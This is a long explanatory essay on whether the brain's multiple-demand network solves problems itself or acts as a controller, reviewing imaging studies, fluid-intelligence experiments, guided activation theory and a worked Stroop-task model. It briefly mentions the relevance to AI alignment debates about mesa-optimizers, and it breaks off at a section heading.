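# Is the brain's multiple-demand network a general problem solver or a control and routing system?

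## The multiple-demand network and the two readings of what it does

The multiple-demand (MD) network is a set of regions in the human brain whose activity rises when almost any task gets harder. Most of it lies in the frontal and parietal lobes, with another patch toward the back of the temporal lobe. Mental arithmetic, remembering a string of digits, and naming the colour of a printed word while ignoring its meaning all engage the network. Specialist regions, by contrast, serve one kind of content, such as faces or language. The neuroscientist John Duncan gave the network its name. Other researchers use the terms "task-positive network", "cognitive control network" or "fronto-parietal attention network", and *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* treats all of these as names for roughly the same regions.

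Hardly anyone doubts that the multiple-demand (MD) network matters when people face a new problem, but researchers disagree about what it contributes. The problem-solver reading is that the network itself generates, tests and chooses steps toward a solution. The controller reading is that it sets rules, attention and task steps, while other regions do the task-specific computing.

### How researchers find it

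Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in each voxel, a cube of tissue a few millimetres across. These changes lag the activity of nearby neurons by several seconds. A scan of someone doing sums picks up reading the digits and pressing the button as well as the arithmetic. To remove the activity from reading and pressing, researchers scan the same person doing a hard and an easy version of the task and subtract the easy scan from the hard one. They then repeat the comparison with tasks that have little in common. Voxels with a stronger signal in the hard version of every task are candidates for the MD network.

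Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, compared easy and hard versions of seven tasks. In the arithmetic task, people added three numbers to a starting number. The added numbers ranged from 2 to 4 in the easy version and from 6 to 8 in the hard one. In a spatial memory task, people kept track of four or eight squares on a grid. In another task, they read either a sentence or a string of made-up words, then judged whether a given item had appeared. The made-up words were the hard version because they are harder to remember.

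Older evidence for the network came mostly from averages over many people, which can show overlap that no individual brain has. Suppose arithmetic and memory occupy separate neighbouring patches in every brain, but the patches sit in slightly different places from one person to the next. The group average would show one blurred patch doing both jobs. Fedorenko and colleagues avoided this problem by using the reading task to pick out responsive voxels in each of 40 people, then measuring those same voxels while 13 to 16 of the people did each of the other tasks. They still found overlap, with most of the 18 regions they examined responding more to the hard version in at least six of the seven tasks. The pattern was weakest in the underside of the frontal lobe toward the front and in the left anterior cingulate, on the brain's inner surface.

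The response was also confined to particular places. Language regions, some of them adjacent, barely reacted to these tasks, and the default mode network, a group of regions that become less active when people concentrate on a demanding task, showed the opposite response. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* reports a similar split over six tasks, with language regions keeping their preference for sentences while MD activity followed difficulty whatever the material. Whether people see or hear the material doesn't seem to matter either. In *Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain*, visual and auditory tasks gave almost identical hard-minus-easy maps, even in individual people.

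This evidence shows where the network is but not what it computes. A region that searches for the answer would be more active during a harder version of a task, but so would a region that only keeps attention on the right digits for longer.

### Anatomy

*A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (Assem, Glasser and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard map of the network. They analysed scans of 449 people, nearly all aged 22 to 35, from the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-mapping effort. They divided each person's cortex into 360 areas, 180 per hemisphere, using its thickness, myelin content, connections and responses to tasks, so an area's borders could differ from person to person.

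They then looked for areas that responded in three comparisons. The first compared a memory task, in which people watched for a picture that matched the one two steps back, with a task that had a single fixed target. The second compared judging whether two pairs of shapes differed in the same way with a simple matching task. The third compared spoken arithmetic with listening to a story. Arithmetic and story listening are different tasks, rather than hard and easy versions of the same one, but Assem and colleagues included the pair because earlier work had shown an MD-like pattern for arithmetic. That makes the comparison slightly circular as a test of generality, though this is fairly harmless for mapping the network.

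Twenty-seven areas per hemisphere passed all three comparisons. Ten of them form the core. They responded more strongly than the average of the 27 in at least two of the comparisons, and their activity was more tightly correlated with one another than with the rest. Assem and colleagues call the other 17 the penumbra. On the cortical surface, the 27 areas form nine separate patches, six in the frontal lobe and the neighbouring insula, two in the parietal lobe and one in the temporal lobe. Parts of the caudate nucleus and the cerebellum, outside the cortex, show the same behaviour. Activity rose in every area in every comparison, but by different amounts. Upper frontal areas responded relatively more strongly to the memory task and upper parietal areas to arithmetic, and this pattern was nearly the same in two separate groups of 210 people.

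Researchers also divide the brain into "resting-state networks" by scanning people who are doing nothing and grouping areas whose activity rises and falls together, even when the areas are far apart. Three of these networks matter here: the frontoparietal network; the dorsal attention network, which has a large part in directing gaze and spatial attention; and the cingulo-opercular network, centred on the insula and the inner surface of the frontal lobe. All ten core MD areas and about half of the penumbra fall inside the frontoparietal network. The rest of the penumbra belongs to the dorsal attention, cingulo-opercular and default mode networks. The frontoparietal network also includes four areas in the right hemisphere and eight in the left that are not MD areas.

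### One network or several?

Better data have revived the concern about averaging across people. In *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, Ladwig, Kermani and colleagues (2026) scanned ten people for about eight hours each and mapped each person's lateral prefrontal cortex, the outer surface of the front of the brain, separately. In the group average, the frontoparietal network covers 36% of this surface, much of it in one continuous area. In individuals it covered 25%, usually in several pieces, and only one of the ten people had the large continuous area. In four people, patches of the language network sat in the middle of what group maps mark as frontoparietal.

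The ten people also did eight control tasks: visual and auditory versions of a memory-updating task and of an attention task, spatial and verbal memory span, and two tasks that required them to override a misleading cue. The dorsal attention network responded in all eight, the frontoparietal network in five and the cingulo-opercular network in four. These results make it harder to equate the MD network with the frontoparietal network.

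The counts are probably weaker evidence than they seem. Each is the number of tasks that passed a significance threshold in a sample of ten, and each depends on where the network borders are drawn. When Ladwig and colleagues redrew the networks from another standard atlas, which splits the frontoparietal network in two, one half responded in all eight tasks and the other in four. Their maps for different control tasks were also fairly similar within one person, with an average correlation of 0.58, while maps of the same task in different people correlated at only 0.27. The correlation between control tasks and tasks of language, social reasoning or imagining past and future events was about zero. Michon, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Brain activation during cognitive control tasks differs substantially between people*, likewise found patterns that vary a lot between people but are reliable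 within each person.

A connectivity result challenges the idea of a single network more strongly. The spots that were active across control tasks tended to lie near the borders between the three networks. At rest, activity correlated more strongly within each network than between co-active spots on opposite sides of a border, so Ladwig and colleagues infer that the spots do not form an independent network. However, the spots correlated across borders more strongly than less active tissue did, which may reflect communication between the networks.

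Defenders of a common core had already found the same borders but interpreted them differently. Assem, Shashidhara and colleagues (2024), in *Basis of executive functions in fine-grained architecture*, scanned 37 people on three tasks: updating memory, switching between rules, and cancelling a button press at a signal. Nine of the ten core areas responded in all three, and within individual people the tasks overlapped in every patch except the temporal one (eight of nine). Activity in each task also shifted toward a different neighbouring network, such as the dorsal attention network for switching and the cingulo-opercular network for stopping, and was often strongest right at the border. Assem and colleagues take this to mean that specialized networks recruit the adjacent part of a shared core.

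They respond to the criticism that blurry scans merge separate networks by arguing that their voxels measured only 2 mm and that single neurons in monkeys show similar overlap. They also built artificial data in which every area was uniformly active and blurred it by up to 20 mm, but this did not reproduce the sharp peaks at the borders. Ladwig and colleagues still allow that spillover between neighbouring networks could explain part of the border activity in their own scans. But *Side-by-side regions in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex estimated within the individual respond differentially* further supports the common core with data from individual brains. One prefrontal region responded to memory load for letters, faces, scenes and words, while its neighbours hardly responded to load.

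Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "network". All sides describe a stable set of patches in each person whose activity rises with difficulty, alongside neighbouring regions whose involvement changes with the task. The evidence seems to favour a stable core with changing partner regions. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* (Mione, Prins and colleagues, 2026), from Duncan's own group, takes much the same view, stating that the existence of MD regions "does not imply homogeneity of function". This matters for the two readings because one part could maintain the goal while another compares the options.

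### The jobs inside a problem

The difference between the two readings becomes clear only when "solving a problem" is divided into smaller jobs. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle psychologists have long used to study planning, makes those jobs easy to see. Three discs of different sizes are stacked on the leftmost of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the right-hand peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each disc can be on any of the three pegs, and size determines the order on each peg, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states. The shortest solution takes 2³ − 1 = 7 moves.

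A solver of the three-disc Tower of Hanoi has to remember the goal, the full stack on the right-hand peg, through all seven moves. It also has to propose moves. Two are legal at the start (the small disc can go to the middle or the right), and three are legal at every later state before the goal. It then has to score those moves. Putting the small disc on the right leaves six moves to go, while putting it in the middle leaves seven, the same as at the start. Counting the discs already on the right-hand peg would not work as a score, because the third move of the shortest solution takes the small disc off that peg. Finally, the solver has to stay focused on the current step, such as clearing the two smaller discs off the largest one, without letting the overall goal distract from it.

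In this debate, *search* means proposing candidates, scoring them against a goal and keeping the best. *Planning* is search over sequences of future actions, using a model of what each action leads to. In the puzzle, planning means working out, before moving any disc, that the small one must go right so that the middle-sized one can go to the middle. *Routing* is deciding which information reaches which region or module, for instance passing the positions of the discs, but not their colours, to whatever does the scoring. A *controller* sets the rules, the focus of attention and the current step for other components, which do the task-specific computing.

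On the problem-solver reading, the MD network does all four jobs. On the controller reading, it holds the goal and the current step and does the routing, while regions that specialize in space, memory or whatever else the problem involves do the proposing and scoring. The readings therefore conflict over proposing and scoring, which hard-minus-easy scans isolate poorly. In a study by Mione and colleagues, for example, 34 people moved their gaze step by step through a maze on a screen. The goal appeared briefly and vanished, and at each step they had to choose between two open locations, picking one closer to the goal if they could. The control version had no goal and only one open location at each step. All ten core MD areas were more active in the maze than in the control version. But the screen showed the possible moves, so participants didn't have to propose them. The two versions also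 differed in both goal-holding and scoring, so the result fits both readings.

Both readings also have to explain the MD network's link to *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems without learned knowledge. Psychologists measure it with tests such as Raven's matrices, in which people choose the missing piece of an abstract pattern. These tests strongly activate the MD network, and damage to the network predicts lower scores.

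Few researchers hold either reading in pure form, and Duncan is an example. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge describes his programme in terms that sound like a controller, with the MD system "selects and assembles" the parts of a mental operation and assigns them their roles. The same description treats fluid intelligence tests as a measure of the network "solving complex problems through attention to simpler, more tractable episodes", which is closer to a solver. An attentional episode is Duncan's term for one focused step of a task with its relevant information bound together, such as clearing the two smaller discs. *Construction and use of mental models* (2025) describes the working model of a situation as a state of the whole brain. Many specialized systems supply its content, and the MD network orchestrates the part in the foreground of attention. On that account,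 the proposing and scoring may not happen in any one place.

The question matters to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because some of them expect a neural network trained on many tasks to learn an internal general-purpose optimizer, possibly with its own objective (a "mesa-optimizer"). If the MD network is a problem solver, the brain is a precedent for this. If it is a controller, the brain is an example of broad competence that comes from coordinating specialized systems.

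## The case that the network solves problems itself

The problem-solver reading borrows an early idea from artificial intelligence, that one general method can handle problems of many kinds. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon also offered as a theory of how people think. The user described a problem to it by listing the possible states, the "operators" that turn one state into another, the ways in which two states can differ, and the operators that reduce each difference. The program then used the same procedure, means-ends analysis, on logic proofs and on puzzles:

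1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick out the most important difference.
2. Choose an operator that reduces this difference.
3. If the current state allows the operator, apply it and return to step 1.
4. If it doesn't, make a subgoal of reaching a state that does, and return to step 1 with the subgoal in place of the goal.

When a line of attack failed, the program backed up and tried another operator.

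In the three-disc Tower of Hanoi, the most important difference at the start is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. The operator that reduces this difference is moving that disc to the right-hand peg. The rules forbid this while the other two discs sit on top, so the program sets the subgoal of moving the middle-sized disc to the middle peg. The small disc blocks that move too and must stay off the middle peg, so the next subgoal is to put it on the right. The program makes this first move with two larger goals still pending, then moves the middle-sized disc to the middle. The small disc now occupies the right-hand peg, so the program puts it on top of the middle-sized one and moves the largest disc across. The same procedure, applied to the middle-sized disc, sends the small disc left and the middle-sized one right. The small disc follows, which makes seven moves, the minimum.

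This is search, because the program proposes operators and evaluates them against a goal, but it examines very few candidates. Subgoals also measure progress better than a count of the discs on the right-hand peg. The third move lowers that count, but it achieves the current subgoal of clearing a place for the largest disc. Each decision is easy on its own, so the difficulty is in finding the right subgoals and keeping the pending ones from interfering with the current one.

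### Mental programs

In *The multiple-demand (MD) system of the primate brain* (2010), Duncan proposed that people reach their goals in a similar way, by assembling subtasks into "structured mental programs", and that MD cortex defines and controls the parts of these programs. He took fMRI and single-neuron recordings to show that activity in these regions concentrates on the content of the current operation, reorganizes quickly when the focus changes, and clearly separates successive steps. A system running something like means-ends analysis would need all of these properties. For instance, while the small disc is being moved out of the way, the plan for the largest disc has to stay available without triggering a move. Duncan himself drew the comparison with symbolic AI, in which programs such as the General Problem Solver manipulate explicit symbols according to rules.

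Three years later, in *The structure of cognition*, Duncan proposed that the network assembles each attentional episode. In Cashin-Garbutt's interview with him, *Attentional episodes and cognitive control* (2018), he gave the example of booking a plane ticket to Japan. The traveller has to log on to a computer, search for a flight and so on, and each step requires different information and actions.

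The emphasis later moved from breaking problems apart to combining the components of each step. Duncan, Assem and Shashidhara (2020), in *Integrated Intelligence from Distributed Brain Activity*, describe the core process as focus and integration, which organizes the components of an operation "into the required computational structure". "Put the small disc on the middle-sized one" and "put the middle-sized disc on the small one" contain the same components, but only the first is legal, so keeping the right items active is not enough. Duncan, Assem and Shashidhara think the MD patches are well placed to combine the components because they lie far apart on the cortex, differ somewhat in their specialities and are strongly connected.

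In *Construction and use of mental models* (2025), Duncan extends this to whole situations. He divides a mental model into an active foreground, carried by firing neurons and coordinated by the MD network, and a much larger latent background, which depends partly on changes in the connections between neurons. Problem solving comes from the interaction between the two. In the Tower of Hanoi, the foreground might hold the small disc and its destination, while the plan for the largest disc stays in the background until it is needed. The General Problem Solver's list of pending goals did roughly the same job.

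A more recent version of the proposal from Duncan's group attributes more to the network. Mione and colleagues write that MD regions encode a distributed model of the critical events in a task, bound together as needed "to direct action selection". If that model determines which action is selected, the network is doing at least some of the scoring. Recordings from monkeys solving mazes are the most direct evidence on whether it does, since they can reveal neurons that signal later moves before the monkey makes the first one.

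Parieto-frontal integration theory, a related view that Rex Jung and Richard Haier published in 2007, more explicitly assigns both proposing and scoring solutions to a brain network. *The Brain as a Distributed Intelligent Processing System* recounts that Jung and Haier reviewed imaging studies of intelligence and concluded that variation within one distributed network predicts how well people reason. Their network includes lateral prefrontal, parietal and anterior cingulate areas that overlap with the MD network, along with temporal and occipital areas that mostly do not. In their theory, parietal areas build an abstract version of the problem, frontal areas test possible solutions, and the anterior cingulate then helps select the response. The evidence, however, consists mostly of correlations between test scores and the size or activity of regions, and a region could show such a correlation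 by holding attention on the problem while other regions tested solutions.

### One puzzle in two layouts

A more specific argument that the network solves problems itself starts from fluid intelligence tests. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020) describe a Raven's matrices item in the same terms as any other problem, with the incomplete grid as the initial state and the completed grid as the goal state. People who do well on these items tend to do well on almost any task. The items also engage the MD network, so finding which part of solving them separates good solvers from poor ones would give a clue to what the network contributes.

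In *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues (2017) proposed that the critical part is splitting a complex whole into simple pieces and attending to each separately. A standard matrix test also requires people to spot how several features vary, remember the part of the answer they have already worked out, and combine the parts to choose among the options, sometimes under a time limit. The researchers therefore asked people to draw the missing figure, so that they could put each part on paper as soon as they had worked it out. In one experiment, the researchers also removed the time limit.

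An item of this kind might show a small circle in every cell, with one shape attached above it, one to its left and one to its right:

| Attached shape | Top left cell | Top right cell | Bottom left cell | Missing cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the circle | triangle | triangle | square | **square** |
| To its left | straight line | wavy line | straight line | **wavy line** |
| To its right | black dot | black dot | white dot | **white dot** |

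In the combined layout, the solver sees one two-by-two grid, and each filled cell contains the circle with all three attachments. A good approach is to start with the shape above the circle. It stays the same across the top row, and the bottom left cell has a square there, so the solver draws a square. The solver then turns to the shape to the left of the circle, which changes from straight to wavy across the top row, so it must also change in the bottom row. A typical mistake would be to copy the straight line from the bottom left cell.

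In the separated layout, each row of the table becomes its own grid, and the solver draws all three parts in one answer box. The comparisons and the answer are the same as before. Both layouts involve three choices between two shapes, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible figures. Separating the grids only removes the need to pick out one attachment and ignore the other two.

In *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (2017), from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, adults solved ten three-part items in a combined layout and ten in a separated layout. Those with low fluid intelligence did badly on the combined items, even though they did not need to hold partial answers in mind. Their errors largely disappeared on the separated items. Scores on the modified test correlated strongly with scores on the Cattell Culture Fair test, a traditional measure of fluid intelligence.

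In *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* (2022), O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 children aged 6 to 10, who had unlimited time. The children drew 56% of the parts correctly in the combined layout and 89% in the separated one. In an item like the example, a child who chose at random between the two versions of each part would get 50%. The most common mistake was choosing the wrong version of a part from those shown. On average, the children did this for 7.8 of the 30 parts in the combined layout and 1.7 in the separated one.

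The children seem to have known the strategy and still had difficulty. The experimenters had taken them through simpler combined items one part at a time and told them to treat the three-part items in the same way. Doing the separated items first also did not improve their scores on the combined ones. In the Cashin-Garbutt interview, Duncan makes a similar observation about patients. Goal management training teaches people with head injuries to stop, remind themselves of the current subgoal and split the task into steps. He says there is evidence that it helps in several conditions, but that it comes nowhere near restoring people to how they were before.

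One result from the children fits the splitting account badly. Adults with low fluid intelligence gained more from the separated layout than adults with high fluid intelligence, but children gained about the same whatever their score. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that nearly all children of this age split problems as poorly as low-scoring adults do. That would explain the equal gains, but fluid reasoning scores still accounted for 14% of the variation on the separated items, against 16% on the combined ones. If the tests mainly measured splitting, the link should have been much weaker when the layout did the splitting, particularly with many children already near the top of the scale. The tests seem to measure something else that still matters on separated items. It could be following instructions, general attentiveness, or the ability to grasp relations, which is central to the rival account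 in *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*. Even a separated item requires the solver to see that the top row's relation also holds in the bottom row.

The design also limits what the adult result can show. Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues built their items to be trivial once split, so anyone who had been failing to split them was likely to improve a lot by doing so. *A core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence* (2021) concludes that standard tests of fluid intelligence measure the ability to organize a problem into easily solved parts. This seems too strong for the hardest items on those tests, where the rule governing even one feature can be difficult to find.

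### Rules waiting in the background

The matrix experiment involved no brain scans, so it is relevant to the MD network only because the network is linked to fluid intelligence. A second line of work measures the network directly, using tasks with several rules. It began with studies of goal neglect, in which people ignore a rule during a task although they can state it accurately before and after. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, found that the ability to keep new task rules in force correlates with fluid intelligence more strongly than several ordinary measures of short-term memory do. People find this harder as the total complexity of the instructions increases, even when they need only a fraction of the instructions at any moment. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues propose that people starting any task have to construct a "mental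 control program" that keeps its parts separate.

Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017), in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, scanned people doing such a task and analysed the results from 36 of them. Before each run of four and a half minutes, participants memorized two or four pairings of a geometric figure with a picture, such as a triangle with a cow. Most of the run was made up of 29-second stretches, each starting with one figure. Pictures followed at one per second, and participants had to press a key whenever they saw the picture paired with that figure. This picture appeared twice in each stretch, as did a lure, a picture paired with a different figure, which participants had to ignore.

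The comparison between two and four rules was unusually well controlled. In the four-rule runs, participants used the two extra rules only in a 15-second period at the start of each half of the run, and the researchers excluded these periods from their main analysis. In both conditions, this left eight stretches governed by two alternating rules. The only difference was that participants in the four-rule runs also had two rules in memory that they did not need at that point.

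The extra rules in the four-rule runs made people miss more of the target pictures. The increase came mainly from the 20 participants with lower fluid intelligence, whose average IQ was 95, compared with 122 for the other 16. Everyone included in the analysis could state the rules before and after each run. Error rates were only about 1% to 4%, so this was a small loss of focus rather than a failure to do the task.

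The MD network's response to the targets and lures was also weaker in the four-rule runs, and the drop was largest in the group with lower fluid intelligence. The researchers excluded pictures that people had responded to incorrectly, so errors alone don't explain the weaker response. Responses to the other pictures and to the figures that announced each rule showed no such effect. A whole-brain search found nothing that survived correction for multiple comparisons, but at a lenient threshold the only areas with the same pattern were in or next to the MD network.

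Tschentscher and colleagues read this as evidence that the network focuses on the currently relevant part of a complex task, and that people with lower fluid intelligence do this less well. Researchers identify the MD network by its stronger response to harder tasks, so the weaker response to the harder condition here needs explaining. Tschentscher and colleagues suggest that poor focus makes the critical pictures stand out less from the stream. This is plausible, and they say they predicted the weaker response. But other studies have found more frontal and parietal activity in people of lower ability, which researchers usually explain as extra effort. An account that allows both results needs a way to predict which one to expect, and looking at responses to critical events is only a start. The finding also needs replication, because the study had 36 people, divided at the middle of the IQ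 range.

*Spatio-Temporal Brain Dynamic Differences in Fluid Intelligence*, which recorded electrical brain activity during nearly the same task, gives this some support. People with higher fluid intelligence showed stronger signals in the lower parietal lobe from 200 milliseconds onward, and in a left frontal region from 300 milliseconds. The timing suggests a difference in how quickly or strongly attention settles on the important picture.

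### Is splitting a problem the same as solving it?

Every result above is compatible with the controller reading. When the matrix items were separated, people who had been failing compared the shapes and drew the answers successfully, so their ability to compare shapes was good enough. They had lacked a way of directing attention to one part at a time, and directing attention is what a controller does. The rule task supports this reading more strongly because it contains no problem to solve. Participants only have to recognize a picture and press a key, yet the MD network's response is still linked to fluid intelligence.

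The best reply for the problem-solver reading is a comparison with the General Problem Solver program. The program chose which difference to reduce next, set subgoals and kept the pending goals in order. Newell and Simon regarded this as problem solving, even though people had to supply the operators, and specify which differences each one reduced, for every new type of problem. If the MD network does the same for a brain in which specialist regions supply the perceptions and possible actions, then calling it a mere controller holds the brain to a stricter standard than the program.

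The strength of this reply depends on where the subgoals come from. In a matrix item, splitting the problem means selecting one of three shapes already on the page. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver has to generate the subgoals by working backwards from a blocked move, for example by working out that the small disc must go right so that the middle-sized one can go to the middle. Choosing among visible parts is attention, whereas generating a subgoal is part of proposing, one of the two jobs on which the readings conflict. Both experiments test only the choice among visible parts. It would be more informative to give some people the subgoals of a puzzle and have others find them, especially if MD activity were measured while they did so.

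The two experiments also do not show that other regions, rather than the network, do the comparing. They measure differences between people, so they cannot identify which region performs a step that everyone does well. The MD network might both pick out the left-hand line and work out that it has to be wavy. Researchers can investigate this by trying to decode the content of a step from the network's activity, although content can be present in a region that did not compute it.

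Duncan's own statements fall between the two readings. He told Cashin-Garbutt that MD cortex mainly serves to "find the simple parts" of a complex problem in order to solve the whole. An abstract for his talk *Attentional episodes and cognitive control*, published by the University of Oxford, gives the core function as "to control complex cognition in a structured sequence of attentional episodes". Assem and colleagues, including Duncan, also start from the need for "a flexible control structure" that selects, modifies and assembles each step.

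These descriptions are compatible if the network finds and orders the steps while much of the work within each step happens elsewhere. On that account, Duncan sees the network as a controller while a step is carried out, but as something closer to a problem solver when it chooses the steps. He attributes great skill in a single field to expertise in that field rather than to general problem solving, so he doesn't treat the network as the whole of intelligence. His claim that the network finds the parts of a problem when nobody has marked them would support the problem-solver reading more than his other claims about it.

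## The case that the network biases other brain pathways: guided activation theory

If the MD network is a controller, its regions must be able to control behaviour without working out what to do. The standard explanation of how they could is guided activation theory, which Miller and Cohen (2001) set out in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*. The theory concerns the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, which contains several of the MD patches. They propose that the prefrontal cortex maintains patterns of activity that represent goals and the means to achieve them. These patterns send bias signals to the rest of the brain, and each signal strengthens one pathway over its competitors.

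Their example is crossing a street. Someone from a country that drives on the right looks left first out of habit. In England, reminders of where they are activate a prefrontal pattern that boosts activity in the weaker pathway, which leads to looking right. If the pattern fades, the visitor looks left again. Each correct crossing also strengthens the weaker pathway itself, so eventually the visitor can look right without thinking about England.

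Miller and Cohen compare the prefrontal cortex to a railway switch operator. The trains, which represent information-carrying activity, run from perception to action without passing through the operator. Miller and Cohen therefore call the role of the prefrontal cortex "modulatory rather than transmissive". They predict that brain scans will sometimes show posterior regions active without the prefrontal cortex, as in well-practised tasks. They expect the reverse to be rare, because a bias signal needs a pathway to act on.

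### From visual attention to control in general

The theory extends an idea about vision that Duncan helped to develop. *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention* (Desimone and Duncan, 1995) starts from a limit on what single neurons can represent. Near the centre of gaze, a neuron in the first visual area of the cortex responds to a patch of the visual field about 0.2 degrees across. A neuron at the far end of the object-recognition pathway responds to a patch about 25 degrees across, which usually contains several objects. A colour-sensitive neuron there might respond equally to one red object and to two yellow ones, so objects compete for the use of these neurons.

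An object can win the competition for processing because it is bright or appears suddenly, or because it matches what the person is looking for. Desimone and Duncan propose that the brain holds a short-term description of the information it needs, called the "attentional template", which gives matching objects an advantage. When people have to report the black letters in a brief display, adding white letters hardly matters, but adding black ones makes each letter harder to report. On this account, attention is the outcome of many such competitions rather than a separate spotlight that moves across the scene.

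Desimone and Duncan suggested that the prefrontal cortex was an important source of the bias but did not specify how it worked. Miller and Cohen supplied a mechanism, and extended the competition from vision to memories, emotions and actions. For the mechanism to work, the prefrontal cortex has to be able to do several things:

- keep a goal active in spite of distractions until the person reaches it
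- replace the goal quickly when circumstances change
- receive information from most other brain systems and send signals back to them
- learn new goals and rules from experience

It also has to do all this without a further controller telling it what to do.

Much of the evidence that the prefrontal cortex meets these requirements comes from monkeys. In experiments by Miller, Desimone and their colleagues, a monkey saw a sample picture, then a series of other pictures, and had to release a lever when the sample reappeared. Some prefrontal neurons maintained activity specific to the sample while the other pictures were shown. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, where the object-recognition pathway ends, lost their sample-specific activity when new pictures appeared, but responded more strongly when the sample returned. Miller and Cohen think the prefrontal memory caused this stronger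 response.

A second experiment shows both learning and breadth of access. Asaad, Rainer and Miller taught monkeys which of two pictures meant "look left" and which meant "look right", then changed the pairing. The largest group of lateral prefrontal neurons, 44%, responded to a particular combination of picture and eye movement. Such a neuron might fire when picture A meant "left", but not when picture B meant "left" or when A meant "right". These neurons represented the current rule more than the picture or the movement alone.

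The sample-matching result makes it harder to apply the theory to the whole MD network. Miller and Cohen contrast the prefrontal cortex with posterior areas, including the posterior parietal cortex, where distractions easily disrupt sustained activity. But the MD network also includes parts of the parietal cortex. The theory therefore applies most directly to the frontal part of the network, and those who see the network as a controller still need to explain what the parietal part does.

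### A worked example: the Stroop task

In the Stroop task, people see colour words in coloured ink, such as the word GREEN in red ink. They read the word equally fast in any ink colour. Naming the ink colour takes about 200 milliseconds longer than reading the word, and a conflicting word typically adds about another 100. Müller, Cieslik and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Stroop-Type Tasks Are Alike*, note that many scanning studies have found higher activity in MD regions when word and ink conflict.

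Miller and Cohen illustrate their theory with a small neural network that was built to do this task in *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990). The network has one pathway for the ink and one for the word, and both lead to the response units "red" and "green". Because people have had more practice at reading words than at naming colours, Cohen and colleagues trained the network on words ten times as often, and the word pathway developed stronger connections. Intermediate units in both pathways have a negative bias that keeps them almost silent. The network also has two "task-demand" units, one for naming colours and one for reading words, each of which can cancel the bias in its own pathway. Miller and Cohen take these two units to represent the prefrontal cortex.

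A toy calculation with round numbers shows how this works. It follows two intermediate units, one responding to the word GREEN and the other to red ink, and assumes that both connect equally strongly to the responses. Each unit adds up its inputs to get a total *x*, and its activity is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which runs from 0 to 1. The word has a weight of 3 and the ink a weight of 2. Both units have a resting bias of −4, and a task unit adds 4 to every unit in its pathway.

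| Task unit switched on | Word unit | Ink unit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 − 4 = −1, activity 0.27 | 2 − 4 = −2, activity 0.12 | "green" |
| Colour naming | 3 − 4 = −1, activity 0.27 | 2 − 4 + 4 = 2, activity 0.88 | "red" |
| Word reading | 3 − 4 + 4 = 3, activity 0.95 | 2 − 4 = −2, activity 0.12 | "green" |

Without control, the word determines the response, but when the colour-naming unit is on, the ink colour does. In one trained version of the real network, the weights were 2.63 for the word and 2.20 for the ink, which give activities of 0.20 and 0.14 without control.

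The colour-naming unit adds the same 4 whether the ink is red or green, so it contains no information about the answer. On a blank screen it raises the activity of every unit in the ink pathway from 0.02 to 0.50, which favours neither response. It also makes these units more sensitive, so that red ink adds 0.38 to the activity of its unit, compared with 0.10 without control. This is a clear example of the controller reading, since one component sets the task and another identifies the colour.

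The calculation also reproduces the lopsided interference. During colour naming the word unit still reaches 0.27, about 30% of the ink unit's activity, and this slows the response. During word reading the ink unit reaches only 13% of the word unit's activity. The relative strength of the two pathways seems to matter more than which finishes first, though reading's greater speed would be a simpler explanation. Glaser and Glaser, whose experiment Cohen and colleagues simulated, showed the colour up to 400 milliseconds before the word, and it still did not interfere with reading. MacLeod and Dunbar taught people to call unfamiliar shapes by colour names. After a day of practice, the ink colour interfered with naming the shapes but not the other way round, and after 20 days the pattern had reversed.

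In the toy calculation, the ink wins whenever the task input exceeds the difference between the two weights, 3 − 2 = 1. Practice at naming colours would shrink this difference, and once the ink weight passed 3, the ink would win without any control. On the controller reading, the MD network responds to difficulty because weak pathways with strong competitors need more bias, and so more prefrontal activity. This explanation suits the Stroop task better than mental arithmetic, where adding 7 is harder than adding 3 although no stronger habit favours a wrong answer. To explain arithmetic, the controller reading has to include the assumption that a weak pathway needs support even without an obvious competitor.

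The network is better evidence that a bias could produce the Stroop pattern than that the brain works this way. Cohen and colleagues set the task units' connections by hand, and they adjusted the strength of attention separately for each experiment they simulated. Some direct support comes from a scanning study by MacDonald and colleagues that Miller and Cohen describe. People found out several seconds in advance whether they would have to name the colour or read the word. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer surface, rose more before colour naming, when there was not yet a word or a colour to process. The anterior cingulate cortex responded later, when a conflicting word appeared. Miller and Cohen suggest that it detects conflict and prompts the prefrontal cortex to strengthen the bias. (A later theory, the expected value of control, has the brain weigh the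 likely reward against the effort.)

### Interfering with the source of the bias

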